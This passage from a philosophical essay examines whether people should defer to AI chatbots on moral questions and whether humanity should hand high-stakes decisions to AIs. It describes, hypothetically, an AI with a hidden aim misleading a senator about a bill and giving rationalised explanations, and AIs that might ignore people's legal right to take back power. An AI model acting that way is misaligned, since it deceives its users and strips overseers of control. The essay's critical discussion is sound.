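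An AI might also reach one answer and give another, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that people liked. For someone deciding whether to follow it, this matters only if it makes the advice worse. If an AI departed from its own conclusions at random, the resulting mistakes would appear in its record like any others. A hidden aim would be more dangerous, because an AI with the hidden aim of protecting its maker from regulation could give excellent advice about weddings and grades for years, and then mislead a senator about a bill. Its record on small matters would be almost no evidence that she could trust it about the bill. She couldn't rely on its explanation either, since, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, an AI's explanation may be a rationalisation of its verdict rather than what produced it. Kevin has less to worry about, because few hidden aims would depend on whether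 his student passes.

### Can an AI give its word?

On Pearlman and Williams's account, deferring in belief means trusting a speaker who vouches for a claim. A chatbot probably can't vouch for anything, because even if it prints the words "I promise", it loses nothing if it is wrong, and nobody can make it apologise to Kevin's student.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between *informants*, whose statements we treat as testimony, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It argues that people treat AI systems as informants about facts but not about the systems' own inner states. If a chatbot is only a source of information about morality, Kevin can still believe its verdict, but he would be treating it as evidence rather than taking anyone's word for it.

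Treating an AI's verdict as evidence rather than testimony won't satisfy the pessimists. If Kevin ought to grasp the reasons behind his moral views for himself, he fails to do so whether he takes a view from a friend or from an instrument. Howell makes the same complaint about moral beliefs read off a brain scan, which involves no testimony.

Action deference avoids the problem because it requires reliance but not trust. You don't need a smoke alarm's assurance to leave the building. Kevin can follow a chatbot's verdict if he has enough evidence that doing so makes him less likely to wrong his student. But without Lois to answer the student's questions, he will have to answer them himself, so he should learn the reasons for the verdict before he acts on it.

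### Adding to one's own reasons

If a chatbot's verdict is evidence, Kevin has to decide what to do with the reasons he already had. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses this question for belief in expert fields such as medical imaging, but much of his discussion also applies to action. He opposes *AI preemptionism*, the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons. This view extends Zagzebski's account of human authorities to AI.

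Lange objects that a reliable AI may still have missed something the user knows, and that its success can make people assume it hasn't. An AI also shows no hesitation or self-doubt, so users find it harder than with a human expert to tell when something has gone wrong. And if it gives no reasons, a user who sets aside her own is left with none at all. (Chatbots do give reasons, though they may not be the real ones.) He therefore thinks an AI's output should add to the user's reasons. She should normally defer, but hold back if:

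1. the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
4. she has reasons of her own that the AI probably didn't consider.

Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference. On moral questions, the first condition alone seems to rule out most chatbots, since nobody has validated their verdicts the way hospitals validate a scanner's. But Kevin can refuse to defer in Lange's sense and still give the verdict some weight. Suppose he thinks failing the student is as likely to be fair as unfair, and that the chatbot gets 65% of such questions right. If it answers that failing him would be unfair, Kevin should be 65% sure that it would be. That is enough reason to pass the student, unless passing him undeservedly would be a much worse mistake than failing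 him unfairly. If Kevin then remembers that the student turned down two extensions, he can add that to his question and ask again, or adjust his confidence himself.

In an urgent case, this takes only a minute. Before acting, Kevin asks himself whether he knows anything important that he left out, whether anyone sensible disagrees, and which mistake would be worse.

Lange hopes that watching for these four problems in daily use will maintain users' skills. It may at first, but the better the AI becomes, the less often a user will find a reason not to defer, and Lange tells her to defer whenever she finds none. A teacher who has overruled her chatbot once in three years will probably stop checking. So his safeguard works least well with the AI systems whose verdicts are most worth following.

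### Advisers that ask questions

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two kinds of AI adviser. An *authority machine* tells you to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, and you are supposed to do it. An *inspiration machine* might ask why someone would choose the pizza, or point out that your last two answers contradict each other, and leave you to draw the conclusion. They favour Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's idea of a "Socratic" adviser that questions the user's reasons and supplies facts but leaves the decision to the user.

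Such an adviser doesn't have to be sincere or an expert. In one of their examples, Rahij often jokes to Sonja, a biologist, that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a chatbot's question could lead Kevin to notice something about his student even if the chatbot had no moral views and its maker had bad motives. But he has to think its questions are worth considering. Sonja usually just laughs at Rahij, but if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests, she would check.

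Landes, Voinea and Uszkai worry that authority machines would cause *moral deskilling*, a loss of moral ability through lack of use, much as people who always follow GPS get worse at finding their own way. They add that if the machine stopped working, its users would be no better at judging than before they had it. A server failure can cut off a chatbot's users all at once, whereas people who rely on friends for advice rarely lose all of them at the same time.

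They aim to improve people's motives, and they say explicitly that whether users end up doing the right thing isn't the question. But it matters to anyone the user might wrong. When Sam saw a child drowning and phoned a friend because he was worried about his suit, the friend should have told him to jump in. Asking Sam what he thought the suit was really worth to him would have been grotesque.

For daily use, an AI's questions are much better than its verdicts. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on Adam Smith to explain why. Smith thought that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Someone who asks a chatbot instead skips the imagining that would have taught her to judge. The author grants that if an AI really does judge better, refusing to defer to it "starts to look like negligence". But the author would let an AI explain to their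 small children why the ocean is salty, and not why they can't take a friend's toy when the friend has two.

An inspiration machine might not inspire much thought. In the British experiments with AdviceAI, a recommendation without reasons influenced people about as much as one with good reasons, so users may treat whatever an adviser tells them as a verdict. Leading questions can also push someone to a conclusion as firmly as an order would, and leave her thinking she reached it herself.

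Kevin could avoid much of this by deciding before he asks. If he writes down his verdict and reasons first, he gets the practice, and he finds out when the chatbot disagrees with him and who seems right afterwards. If it disagrees and he has a few days, he can ask what he has missed and talk to the student. If the grades are due in ten minutes, he should act on whichever verdict he has better reason to trust, allowing for how bad each mistake would be. A woman who asks a chatbot about every text message to her sister has less of an excuse, because she can apologise if she words one badly, and she is giving up practice she may need when something serious happens.

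### Handing over the big decisions

So far, the person asking the AI still makes the decision. Some writers think humanity as a whole should eventually give up that role. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking) whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours. Bostrom had earlier written in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that such an AI could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit.

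The condition about ethics matters less for action than for belief. If good moral judgment requires sympathy as well as intelligence, it might be strange to believe a brilliant AI that has no sympathy, but the AI could still be right more often than we are about how to treat prisoners or animals. A bigger difficulty is that the principle assumes we already know that the AI is the better judge, and doesn't help us find out whether it is.

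Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, faces this difficulty more directly. In the essay, which the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026, the pseudonymous blogger argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. These should be AIs that change their values in response to moral arguments, since every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours is probably making some now. Before handing over, we should look for:

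1. strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims;
2. real philosophical ability, including some moral views that people don't share;
3. a willingness to keep revising their values;
4. preferences that are stable unless there is good reason to change them;
5. intelligence equal to the decisions we give them, and far beyond ours before we give them most decisions;
6. a good record on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

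Bentham's Bulldog thinks advice from AIs wouldn't be enough. If AIs told people that the suffering of wild animals was a moral disaster, most people might not believe it, and many who did would do nothing, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop. Handing decisions over to the AIs would avoid both problems. Society would do what the AIs judged right because they judged it right, even if no citizen agreed.

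Such a handover is action deference on the largest possible scale, and it requires nobody to believe the AI's verdicts. Citizens could still form, understand and argue about their own moral views. Someone who was pessimistic only about believing moral testimony would have no grounds to object, yet the handover is far more alarming than Eleanor taking a friend's word about meat.

### Would people lose their say?

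An obvious objection is that a handover would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog has several replies. Most minds in the future may be digital, and denying all of them a say would be worse than outvoting humans. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. Perhaps a political system should be judged by how good its decisions are rather than by who makes them, since we already exclude children from voting and leave most decisions to representatives. Even if losing the vote is a real loss, a handover might be worth it if it benefited billions of beings for every person who lost a vote.

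The first reply supports a different conclusion from the rest of the essay. If digital minds have interests, that is a reason to give them votes, but people don't get votes for being wise. A billion digital minds might vote as selfishly as anyone else. But the argument from better judgment would favour giving power to a few excellent AIs even if they had no interests.

The comparison with representatives also leaves out that voters can remove their representatives. Even if people had a strong reason to do what the AIs advise, the AIs wouldn't have a right to be obeyed, as with Nora and Ruth. Likewise, Enoch's vote still belongs to him even though he may have to vote as Alon says.

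The Cosmos Institute essay adds Adam Smith's objection to the "man of system", who thinks he can arrange people as easily as chess pieces. People have their own aims, and plans that ignore this tend to produce disorder. This is a serious objection to a government using AI to plan everything. But Bentham's Bulldog can answer that if leaving people alone works best, wise AIs would know that and do so.

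### Taking power back

Ruth could stop halfway through her report, and if Nora's advice turned out badly, she could ask someone else next time. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that handing over power is irreversible, and recommends making an early handover reversible if possible, through a legal process that would let people take back control.

Whether to let AIs govern now or test them for longer depends almost entirely on whether people could reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AIs that seem ready would govern badly, and that ten more years of testing would cut this to 1%. Over the next thousand years, handing over now would bring an expected 100 years of bad government. Waiting would bring about 20, even if people governed badly for the whole ten years. But if people could always spot a mistake and replace the AIs within five years, handing over now would bring an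 expected six months of bad government, and it would be silly to wait.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping power in human hands carries similar risks, because people have kept harmful institutions in place for centuries. If humanity has to make decisions in the next ten years that will determine the distant future, the harm from waiting could also last far longer than ten years. Those are good reasons to ask AIs for advice now. But a legal right to take back power works only if the AIs respect it. People would most need that right against AIs that had gone badly wrong, and those AIs might not respect it.

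People would also find it hard to know when to use the right. A shocking verdict is usually a sign that an adviser has gone wrong, as it would be if Nora approved of beating the trainees. But Bentham's Bulldog expects the correct moral view to look "bizarre and alien" to us, so people could no longer rely on that sign. The essay compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and notes that people would veto exactly the moral corrections they most needed. But they would also veto the worst mistakes, and they might not be able to tell the two apart. Carlsen's results show that he should have the last word about chess. To test AIs' philosophical ability, the essay suggests benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers, but those philosophers would mostly have to go by their own moral views.

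Bentham's Bulldog also worries that companies or governments would build AIs to serve their own interests. The essay praises Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for hoping that Claude will be good by the standard of a "true, universal ethics", if there is one, but that hope isn't evidence that Claude is good in this way. A better safeguard in the essay is to hand over only when leading AIs from different companies agree on a plan. This should help against a company that rigs its own AI, but less against mistakes the AIs share. Kim and colleagues' results suggest there could be many of these, particularly among the most capable models.

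People would also have to remain able to judge whether the AIs were governing well. If a teacher can get out of practice by letting a chatbot grade her students, a society that had left every important moral decision to AIs for fifty years might have few people who could tell when to take power back. Bentham's Bulldog recommends a period of consultation before a handover, which would keep people in practice and could last as long as they still found mistakes.
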